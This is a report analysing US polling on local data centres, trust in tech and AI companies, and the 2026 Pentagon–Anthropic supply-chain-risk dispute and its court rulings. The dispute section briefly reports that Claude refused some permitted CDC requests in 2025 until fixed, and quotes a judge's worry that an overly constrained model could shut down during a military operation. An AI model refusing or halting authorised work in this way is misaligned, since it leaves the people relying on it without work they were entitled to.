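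Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, has asked voters an identically worded question four times. In August 2025, 42% said they would oppose a data centre near their home, and in February 2026 51% did, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Futurism reported the third result as about 70%, and in August 2026 the share was roughly 75% of 2,045 voters. These results are not quite independent confirmation of Change Research's polling, because Embold Research, which carried out the August 2026 poll for Heatmap, is Change Research's research arm. If its online samples contain too many opponents of data centres, both series will overstate opposition.

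But other pollsters found the same movement. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July. Each survey had about 1,300 respondents, so the 12-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. Annenberg offered the option of neither supporting nor opposing construction, which 25% chose, and this helps to explain why its figure is lower than Heatmap's.

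In Wisconsin, Marquette University Law School asked whether the benefits of large data centres outweighed the costs. It polled 846 registered voters on October 15–22, 2025, and 818 on February 11–19, 2026. The share who thought the costs were greater changed as follows, according to Marquette Law School (2026):

| Costs outweigh benefits (%) | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 55 | 70 |
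| Republicans | 53 | 55 |
| Independents | 55 | 76 |
| Democrats | 56 | 85 |

Charles Franklin, who directs the poll, ranked this among the most sudden shifts in its 14 years (Marquette Law School, 2026). The two questions differed slightly, because in October Marquette mentioned that Microsoft had just dropped a Wisconsin project after local opposition, and in February it did not. The mention could have pushed answers either way, but it would be very strange for a wording change to move Democrats by 29 points and Republicans by 2. Opposition also did not fall back afterwards. By July 2026, 76% of Wisconsin voters thought the costs were greater (WisPolitics, 2026). Marquette's national polls moved in the same direction, from 62% in January to 69% in April, according to The Center Square.

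Virginia has more data centres than almost anywhere else. The Washington Post (2023) and George Mason University's Schar School polled 1,002 registered voters there on March 21–26, 2023, and 69% said they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community. When they asked 1,101 voters the same question on March 26–31, 2026, 35% said so. Halper, Clement and colleagues report the results in *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned against*. Among Democrats, comfort fell by 44 points, to 28%. The two polls can't show when between 2023 and 2026 Virginians changed their minds, but national surveys suggest that much of the fall came after early 2025.

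### What drove the change

Growing dislike of AI does not explain the rise in opposition to local data centres well. In Annenberg's surveys, that opposition rose by 12 points, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference within the margin of error. Demand for more regulation of AI did not change either. Heavy users of AI were much more hopeful about the technology than people who never used it, but they were almost as likely to oppose data centres (60% compared with 64%).

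In an April 2026 Change Research poll, some voters read that data centres power technologies such as AI, while others read only that they store and process data. Support for building data centres nationally was 35% in the first group and 37% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People who dislike AI are still more likely to oppose data centres. In Marquette's February poll, 79% of Wisconsin voters who thought AI was developing too quickly saw more costs than benefits in data centres, compared with 45% of everyone else. People who had long disliked AI may have begun during 2025 to connect it with the data centres being built near them. Their view of AI would not have changed, but it would now make them less favourable to data centres. By April 2026 that connection may have been so familiar that mentioning AI in a question did not increase opposition.

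The construction itself is a more likely cause of the change. Large projects by Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon became visible in many places during 2025, and public hearings brought them into local politics. By the middle of the year, about two-thirds of voters had heard at least something about data centres. This resembles the thermostatic response, except that people were reacting to the amount of building rather than the amount of policy. People who wanted some data centres got a great many, and demand for more fell. If this explanation is right, opposition should ease where construction stops.

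Which drawback of data centres bothers people most depends on how the pollster asks. When Change Research asked directly about electricity prices, 88% of voters were at least somewhat concerned. When Marquette asked people to pick the two most important drawbacks from a list of five, 52% chose water use, 45% chose the view that we should not develop AI, and 35% chose electricity bills. The Harvard Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) also gives more weight to possible effects on community life than to electricity prices.

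Economic arguments have not helped the industry much. In Virginia, 56% of voters agreed that data centres were good for job growth, but many of them evidently still didn't want one nearby. Loudoun County has cut its property tax rate by 30% over the past decade with the help of data centre revenue, yet 51% of its voters thought data centres were making their tax bills worse.

Party leaders seem to have affected which voters changed their views most. In The Center Square's *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit* (2025), Franklin attributed the identical answers from Wisconsin's Republicans and Democrats in October 2025 to the issue being new, with no candidates yet campaigning on it. Four months later, the two groups were 30 points apart. The Trump administration had made AI infrastructure a priority, which gave Republicans a reason to keep their views and Democrats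 a reason to turn against data centres. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* describes a national poll from July 2026 with a gap in the same direction. In that poll, 53% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data centre within three miles of home, compared with 33% of Trump voters.

But elite cues cannot fully explain the change in opinion. Wisconsin's independents moved by 21 points with no party leader to follow. Republicans also became less favourable, and Annenberg found that 54% of them opposed a new data centre in their area. President Trump's support for building has not persuaded local majorities. In September 2026 he was accusing communities that block data centres of choosing poverty, while 69% of Americans opposed having one near them, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

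### What states and counties did

Local opponents were winning fights over data centres before the national majority turned against building them. Halper and colleagues cite Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition and counted at least 48 projects, worth $156 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in 2025. At the start of that year, most voters still favoured building data centres in their own area. County boards answer to the people who come to their hearings, and the number of groups fighting data centres doubled in a year to nearly 400.

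In April 2026, Prince William County in Virginia gave up one of the largest projects, the Digital Gateway, a campus of up to 37 buildings beside the Manassas battlefield. Its supervisors had spent years defending the project's zoning changes in court. They voted to drop their appeals a day before the Post published its poll, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virginia voter support for new data centers collapses*. The published poll therefore did not cause the vote, though the supervisors had already heard a lot from the same public.

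State legislators considered 238 bills on data centres in 2025 and passed 40. In April 2026 Maine's legislators passed a measure to block new data centres drawing more than 20 megawatts until the autumn of 2027. By the summer, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres. Democrats run New York and Republicans run Texas, and one might expect pauses under both parties when majorities in each object to local construction.

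Virginia responded more cautiously. In the Post-Schar School poll, 67% of voters wanted to end the sales tax exemption for data centres. Governor Abigail Spanberger resisted, partly because she feared breaking contracts, and argued that "Virginia should be a place that keeps its commitments." The state kept the exemption, which Augusta Free Press values at $1.9 billion a year, and added a tax on data centres' energy use that should raise about $600 million. Voters had changed their minds within three years, but the state found it much harder to undo the promises it had made to companies when data centres were popular.

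### After the warnings of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, leaders of AI companies publicly called for a slowdown, and some employees resigned over safety. If this alarmed the public, the share of people saying that AI was moving too fast should have risen. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of adults said AI was moving too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Boston 25 News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

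That is no higher than before the warnings. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that early in the year 60% of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. YouGov (2026) found 71% of Americans saying "too fast" on May 9–11. Another YouGov (2026) poll found 65% three weeks later, but the fall probably wasn't real. The three answers add up to 100% in the first poll and only 88% in the second, so the second evidently also counted people who weren't sure. Among those who gave an opinion, the share rose slightly, from 71% to 74%.

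Results from different pollsters are only roughly comparable. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) lists a Politico poll from that same May in which only 44% thought AI was developing too quickly. The autumn readings make a very large jump in public alarm unlikely, but a rise of about five points could easily have gone unnoticed.

Broader opinions of AI also seem to have changed little since the spring. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The poll offered no middle answer, and its 57% is close to the 55% and 57% that Quinnipiac and NBC found in March on similar questions. A third of people saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. In mid-September, most of the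 2,051 adults polled in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop.

The main evidence that concern about AI has risen is YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a poll taken on September 18–21. The poll covers how serious people think AI's risks are, and that concern can grow even if the shares of people who favour and oppose AI stay the same.

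Democrats and Republicans may also have begun to diverge. In YouGov's two spring polls, Democrats were only 9 and 5 points more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too fast. In October, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so. YouGov's September poll found a similar gap on a different question, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious. Trump had dismissed the warnings as a "hoax", which should reassure Republicans more than Democrats. But CBS News found in September that views of AI did not closely follow party. The October figures come from a different pollster than the spring ones, so differences in samples or wording could explain some of the apparent change.

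## Opinion of technology companies, 2015 to 2026

Most AI developers are too new to have a long polling record, but pollsters have asked about the wider technology industry for more than a decade. That industry includes Google, Meta and Microsoft, which now build much of the world's AI. Americans viewed it favorably in 2015 but much less so in 2019.

### The fall after 2015

In 2015, 71% of Americans told Pew Research Center that technology companies had a positive effect on the way things were going in the country. By the summer of 2019, that share had fallen to 50%, and the share who saw a negative effect had risen from 17% to 33%, according to Pew's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact*. Gallup and Knight Foundation's *Techlash?* reports a similar decline for the internet industry, which 60% of people viewed positively in 2015 and 43% in 2019.

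Two polls taken four years apart cannot show when the fall happened or what caused it, but technology companies received much bad publicity in between. In 2017 Facebook disclosed that Russian operatives had used the site to try to influence American politics. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. That year 72% of the public thought it likely that social media sites deliberately censored political opinions. Opinion of the industry worsened among supporters of both parties. UPI (2019) reports that the positive share fell from 72% in 2015 to 44% in 2019 among Republicans, and from 74% to 54% among Democrats.

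Some individual companies stayed trusted for longer. In mid-2018, a few months after the Cambridge Analytica reports, Amazon and Google were still the second and fourth most trusted institutions in the American Institutional Confidence poll, though Facebook was already third from the bottom. In 2021, the poll's researchers surveyed 2,370 of the original 5,400 respondents again and added some new ones. Brookings' *How Americans' confidence in technology firms has dropped* reports that average confidence in each of the three companies, on a scale from 1 to 4, fell by between 13% and 18%, more than for any other institution.

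Confidence fell in every age, racial, educational and party group studied, and fastest among the youngest fifth of the panel. The researchers had expected confidence to rise, at least in Amazon and Google, because people had relied heavily on both companies during the pandemic.

Republicans' confidence in the three companies fell over 50% more than Democrats'. But Good Authority's *Since 2018, Republicans have lost confidence in U.S. institutions* reports that Republicans lost confidence in every institution on the list except the local police, so some of their disillusionment had little to do with technology. Democrats' views of most other institutions hardly changed, but they also lost confidence in all three companies. This is better evidence that people were reacting to something about the companies.

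Republican opinion seems to have dropped most sharply between 2020 and 2021. TheBlaze's *Gallup polling shows decline in Republicans' confidence in big tech, big business* reports that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in large technology companies rose from 23% to 46%. This rise is far larger than chance would produce, even though only about 310 Republicans answered and the margin of error was 7 points. Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump's accounts between the two surveys. *Tech Poll* (2021), from CGO, a research centre at Utah State University, found that 53% of conservatives and 28% of liberals distrusted Google.

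### Did regard recover?

At first sight it did, slightly. Pew Research Center's *From Businesses and Banks to Colleges and Churches* (2024) puts the positive share at 53%, up from 50% in 2019. But the 2019 survey was by telephone and the 2024 survey was online, and on this question the mode effect is large:

| Technology companies have a positive effect (%) | 2015, phone | 2019, phone | 2019, online | 2021, online | 2024, online |
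|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 71 | 50 | – | – | 53 |
| Republicans | 72 | 44 | 58 | 38 | 49 |
| Democrats | 74 | 54 | – | 63 | 58 |

The two Republican figures for 2019 differ by 14 points, presumably because the second comes from Pew's online panel. On the telephone, 18% of people volunteered that the effect was mixed or neutral, or gave no opinion, while almost everyone online chose positive or negative. Among people who chose positive or negative, the positive share was 81% in 2015, 60% in 2019 and 55% in 2024. This correction is rough, since people who would rather not choose may lean one way when they have to, but the corrected figures show no sign of a recovery.

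Positive opinion of technology companies among Republicans regained 11 of the 20 points it had lost in online surveys between 2019 and 2021. Among Democrats, it fell from 63% in 2021, a Pew figure quoted in Hedgeye's *NewsWire* (2021), to 58% by 2024.

Since 2020, Gallup has also asked how much confidence people have in "large technology companies". The share answering "a great deal" or "quite a lot" was 32% in 2020, 26% in 2022, 27% in 2024 and 20% in June 2026, according to Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026). Gallup interviews about 1,000 people a year, so the 12-point fall since 2020 is twice what chance could plausibly explain, but the 4-point drop in the last year may be due to chance. The parties had also changed places by 2026, when 29% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats had confidence in these companies, and half of Democrats had "very little".

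### What a reputation score measures

The best-known annual ranking of companies' reputations is the Axios Harris Poll 100. According to its 2026 methodology, The Harris Poll first asked 6,226 Americans in December 2025 to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst. The 100 companies named most often went into the ranking. Between February 13 and March 3, 2026, a second sample of 18,523 people said which of the 100 they knew. Each person then rated two companies they were very or somewhat familiar with on six dimensions, and Harris combined the ratings into a score. About 325 people rated each company. General questions about AI and politics were in separate surveys in April and May.

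In 2024, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Axios reports that this gap had grown to 12 points by 2026, and that the partisan gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok had also widened. OpenAI ranked 68th, while Anthropic ranked 15th and had a partisan gap of 1 point.

Harris does not give margins of error for these gaps, but we can estimate them. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points on the 100-point scale, and about 120 people from each party rate a company, the margin for a single gap is about 5 points:

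1.96 × √(20²/120 + 20²/120) ≈ 5

The margin of error for a change in the gap from one year to another is about 7 points, so OpenAI's increase of 11 points is probably real. Anthropic's true gap could be several points in either direction. The company entered the ranking only in 2026, as The Washington Times notes, so nobody can say whether its gap was wider or narrower before.

A reputation score reflects only the opinions of people who know the company, and it combines their judgements of different things. In past editions these have included products, growth and ethics, so a company could score well because people find its chatbot useful, even if they doubt that it is safe.

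Like net trust, the score can change even when nobody changes their mind. The first people to rate a new company are often its customers or people who follow the industry, and those who start rating it as it becomes famous may be less enthusiastic. OpenAI was much better known in 2026 than in 2024, so new raters may account for some of its partisan gap.

### How thin these opinions are

In spring 2026, 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic, 80% had none of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and 44% had none of OpenAI. Among people who don't use AI, the share with no opinion was roughly 20 points higher for each company. Laughlin, who reports these Morning Consult figures, warns, "These are not hardened opinions."

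People who have heard of the companies may still be unable to tell them apart. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (Slingshot Strategies, 2026) recorded spoken answers to open questions from 1,087 adults. When asked about six companies by name, most had little to say because they didn't know enough to distinguish between them.

Polls about technology companies can contradict each other badly. Anthropic did well in the Harris ranking, and more adults trusted it than distrusted it in Morning Consult's tracking. But *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), published by the consultancy Veleonis, reported an early May poll of 1,566 registered voters in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all had negative net ratings, from −20 to −42 points. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft averaged +20 points in the same poll.

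If opinion of Anthropic had collapsed in a few weeks, Morning Consult's daily interviews would have shown some of the drop in April. More likely, the polls reached different people and treated uncertainty differently. Veleonis's voters were unusually sceptical of AI, with 68% more concerned than excited about it, compared with 52% in Pew's June survey. Voters who barely know Anthropic but have to rate it may give their opinion of AI instead.

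Opinions this weak might be easy to change, as they were in the Patriot Act experiment. The largest group of Slingshot's respondents, 34%, expressed outrage or disgust when told that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, many without their consent, and more than 23,000 of children.

But the interviewer had just told them about it. People with no opinion of a company are also the people least likely to read news about it, and 13% of the sample volunteered that they had not heard of the Grok scandal at all. The effect of an event on the national figure is roughly:

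change in total = share who hear of it × net share of them who change their minds

If a scandal reaches a fifth of the public and turns a quarter of those people against a company, its rating moves by only 5 points. xAI's net trust fell by 5.5 points in the year to April 2026, the largest drop among the ten AI brands Morning Consult follows. But Perplexity's, an AI search company with no comparable scandal, fell by 5.4 points, so it is hard to attribute much of xAI's fall to the images.

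Both arguments can be right. Ordinary news about an AI developer should barely affect the national figures, while a story that dominates the news for weeks could change them a lot, especially if all the coverage points the same way. Even widely followed news does not always change opinion much. In September 2026, 69% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society was 39%, up from 36% in August, a difference that could be due to chance.

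### Trust in company leaders

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies, and this was already true in 2023. In July of that year, 82% of voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI, commissioned the poll.

Later polls point in the same direction, but their results depend heavily on how pollsters count respondents who don't know. In Morning Consult's May 2026 survey, 12% agreed that AI companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that untrustworthy people ran the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement.

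A CNBC and Generation Lab survey of 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 found much less favourable views. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* reports that 76% did not trust Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to act responsibly on AI. The figure was about 70% for OpenAI's Sam Altman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. In the Veleonis poll, by contrast, Amodei had the least negative net rating of the three executives, at −33, compared with −51 for Altman and −66 for Zuckerberg.

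Among the young people surveyed, 35% said they trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella and 65% said they didn't. These figures add up to 100%, which suggests that the survey had no "don't know" option. If so, people who had never heard of Amodei probably said they didn't trust him. Lack of fame can't explain all the results, since Nadella, who is not especially famous, did best in both polls.

Some of these executives issued the warnings of autumn 2026. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of adults worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A month later, Johnson (2026) wrote in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most American voters did not trust AI companies' leaders to make decisions in society's best interests. None of these polls repeats an earlier question about leaders, so they can't show whether the warnings raised or lowered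 trust.

### Party leaders or company conduct

In 2021, Republicans were more hostile to technology companies than Democrats were, but Democrats are now the more hostile party. This may be because people base their view of a company on its relationship with their party's leaders, or because they judge it by what it does.

The timing suggests that party leaders influenced these opinions. Harris dates the reversal in technology companies' reputations to the period since 2024, in which Trump returned to office and embraced the industry. The partisan gap also widened at several companies at once, including a social network and a chip maker, which have little in common except their place in politics. Average net trust in ten AI brands also diverged by party in Morning Consult's polling, falling among Democrats from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026 while staying near 18 among Republicans.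 Another chart in the same report has Democrats at 10.9 for March and April, so the fall may have been smaller. Slingshot found that opinions of Grok had less to do with the product than with what people already thought of Musk.

British opinion fits this account too. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 59% of Britons had an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 50% for big technology companies and 64% for social media companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Supporters of different parties gave similar answers, but views differed widely by AI use. Among people who used AI every day, 41% were positive, while 76% of those who never used it were negative. Evidently, people can dislike AI companies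 without a partisan dispute about them, though it may take such a dispute to create a gap between parties.

The earlier American decline is harder to explain by party affiliation. Between 2015 and 2019, positive views fell by 28 points among Republicans and 20 among Democrats. Politicians in both parties were attacking the industry by then, so their supporters could have been following them, but the politicians had real scandals to cite.

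Anthropic's ratings should help separate the two explanations, because its relations with the Trump administration broke down in early 2026 over the company's limits on military use of its AI. If Republicans simply followed the president, those who knew the company should have rated it badly. Its high rank and small partisan gap suggest that they rated it about as well as Democrats did. However, Harris stopped collecting ratings on March 3, so some people may have answered before they heard of the dispute.

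Trump's support also has limited benefits for the industry, because Republicans can think well of OpenAI and still want the government to restrain it. In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Republican voters wanted stricter regulation of AI, as did 80% of Democrats, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

The two explanations are difficult to separate because a company's dealings with politicians are part of its conduct. Facebook suspended Trump in 2021, and Altman stood beside him in January 2025 to announce a huge data centre project. Republicans and Democrats could both have been judging the companies by such decisions and still have reached opposite conclusions. On this evidence, party leaders probably explain much of the gap between the parties since 2024, but not the low opinion of technology companies that both parties held by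 2021.

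## The US government and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million to bring Anthropic's AI into its work. Eight months later it declared Anthropic a risk to national security, a label it had never given an American company. Within weeks, other officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic again. Anthropic sued, and the case put months of private emails on the record, so officials' attitudes are easier to track here than usual.

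### From contractor to supply-chain risk

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin describes this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found that the Pentagon saw no security risk in these terms at the time and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

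In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The emails stayed polite even as newspapers began reporting the disagreement.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep hostile suppliers out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions, arguing that Claude was essential to national security.

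Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and wrote that the government would not do business with the company again. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all dealings with Anthropic, including those unrelated to defence. Both men gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude.

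Hegseth signed the formal decision on March 3. It relied on a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received Hegseth's letter the same day.

### What each side argued

The Pentagon mainly argued that it should decide how the military uses its tools. O'Brien and Toropin's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose Anthropic had forbidden. The Pentagon therefore objected to the company having any say in how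 the military used Claude.

The Pentagon also had practical worries. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had raised doubts with a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. A commander who depends on a model needs to know beforehand that it will work. Since Anthropic trains each new version, it could also build its own moral judgements into Claude without telling the Pentagon.

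Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without human control. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. Amodei said the two limits covered broad areas of use, not decisions during operations, and told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation Michael had mentioned. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

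The two sides agreed that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere, but disagreed about whether it could also stop other companies from using Claude. In court, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once it was running on military systems, leaving its concern about Claude's training. That concern has some basis, since in 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, until Anthropic fixed the problem. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the remaining difference was its distrust of Anthropic.

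### Mythos and the White House

On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company warned it could make cyberattacks much more powerful. Ten days later Amodei was at the White House discussing how Anthropic and the government could work together, seven weeks after Trump had ruled out doing business with the company.

Relations then warmed, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic talked to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, about protecting banks, hospitals and other essential services, and its staff met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The White House invited Amodei to the signing of an executive order on AI in May, but later cancelled the event.

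The Pentagon kept defending the label in court, and Anthropic did not take part in an Army exercise on AI and cyberattacks that included Google and OpenAI. But Lin cites April news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos. In May, Michael called the model "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

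Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on June 12 the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company had to switch both models off for every customer. The directive came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Cato Institute (2026). The power of Mythos, which had given officials a reason to work with Anthropic, also gave them a reason to control the model.

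### Two laws and two rulings

On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She struck down the supply-chain label challenged in her court, Trump's government-wide ban, and Hegseth's order to contractors.

Six days later Lutnick told a reporter, "We trust Anthropic", and said the company had done what the government asked. The next day Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The two men differed in attitude, but Michael was right about the law, because Hegseth had applied the label under two statutes and Lin had ruled on only one.

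On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other label by two votes to one.

| | Section 3252 of US defence law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk covered** | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | A person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| **Court** | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
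| **Ruling** | Label unlawful, August 27 | Label lawful, September 25 |
| **Latest known position** | Struck down; an earlier government appeal still open in October | In force; Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending in November |

Lin and the appeals court disagreed partly because the two laws they applied are worded differently. Lin held that Anthropic was not the kind of saboteur that Section 3252 describes. The appeals court held that the other law requires no malice. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

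The rulings contradict each other on the government's motive. Lin thought officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals court found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the label, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. Timing cannot settle the question because Amodei made his refusal and his public criticism in the same statement. Michael gave both reasons in his memo, writing that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose further when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

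The courts also disagreed about urgency. Lin found that the government should have let Anthropic respond before punishing it. The appeals court excused the haste because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger.

Civilian agencies can use Claude, and contractors can deal with Anthropic outside their Pentagon work. For Pentagon work, The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to treat the surviving designation as an active requirement. They may have to report where they use Claude and remove it if told to.

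On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration urged the court on November 18 to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided as of the last reports in late November, so the label was still in force going into December. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk.

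### How the public reacted

Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults online on February 25, two days before Trump and Hegseth acted. The poll's margin of error was 2 points. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, commissioned it and published the results as *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,541 registered voters on March 8–12, with a margin of error of 2.6 points.

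| Anthropic's side / Pentagon's side (%) | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF: companies may restrict uses / must give the military full access | 53 / 29 | 58 / – | 43 / – |
| ITIF, people aware of the dispute: penalising Anthropic is overreach / is necessary | 50 / 35 | 57 / – | 39 / 44 |
| Change Research: agree more with Anthropic / with Hegseth | 47 / 31 | 78 / 4 | 14 / 62 |

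More people sided with Anthropic than with the Pentagon on all three questions, but the partisan gap in support for Anthropic was 15 points on the first, 18 on the second and 64 on the third. Change Research's own figure for Republicans contradicts its claim that support for Anthropic held across party lines, though independents favoured the company by 60% to 17%.

The wide gap between the parties in March looks like the effect of elite cues. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic by then, and the question named Hegseth. But the polls cannot show how much Republicans had changed their minds since February, because a question that mentioned Hegseth might have divided the parties then too. The wording may also have increased support for Anthropic, since Change Research told voters that the company's rules were meant to prevent misuse.

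In the February survey, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute and only 12% had heard a lot, so many were judging the principle from the pollster's explanation. None of the three questions measures favourability, because a person can defend a company's right to set limits without liking or trusting it.

The app figures measure behaviour. Anthropic said that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March, and Claude became the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. Semafor's *Anthropic’s popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026) also reports a surge in people deleting ChatGPT after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Some of these people were probably taking sides, but others may have been curious after seeing Claude in the news. The sign-ups were also too few to change national opinion much, since a full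 week of them would have come to about 3% of American adults even if every new user had been one.

There is little sign of a lasting effect on opinion. Neither pollster has published results from asking its questions again. Morning Consult's separate tracking, which does measure trust in Anthropic, showed no clear change over the year to April 2026, and the Harris reputation survey ended too early to show an effect. The downloads may have brought Anthropic long-term customers, but the March figures don't show how many stayed.

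### Several attitudes in one government

In early September the US government both trusted Anthropic and considered it a security risk. Officials' different jobs explain much of this. Michael was responsible for technology that the military wanted to use without asking anyone's permission, and Anthropic's two limits conflicted with that. Cairncross had to worry about attacks on hospitals and banks, which Mythos could help prevent. He could want that help even if Anthropic kept its terms, but it gave Michael no reason to accept them.

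Mythos changed some officials' interests much faster than the courts could settle the dispute. The White House meeting came ten days after the model was announced, while the litigation was still going after eight months. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* also identifies Mythos as the reason the administration, which had dropped safety-testing requirements in January 2025, began to consider reviewing models before their release.

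Mythos may not have been the only cause. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to repair its relations with the White House. Curi reports that it also gave a co-founder, Tom Brown, a larger role in those relations after personality differences under Amodei had made the conflict worse. Lin had suspended Trump's ban on March 26, so civilian agencies could legally work with Anthropic. These explanations are compatible, and the timing does not show which mattered most.

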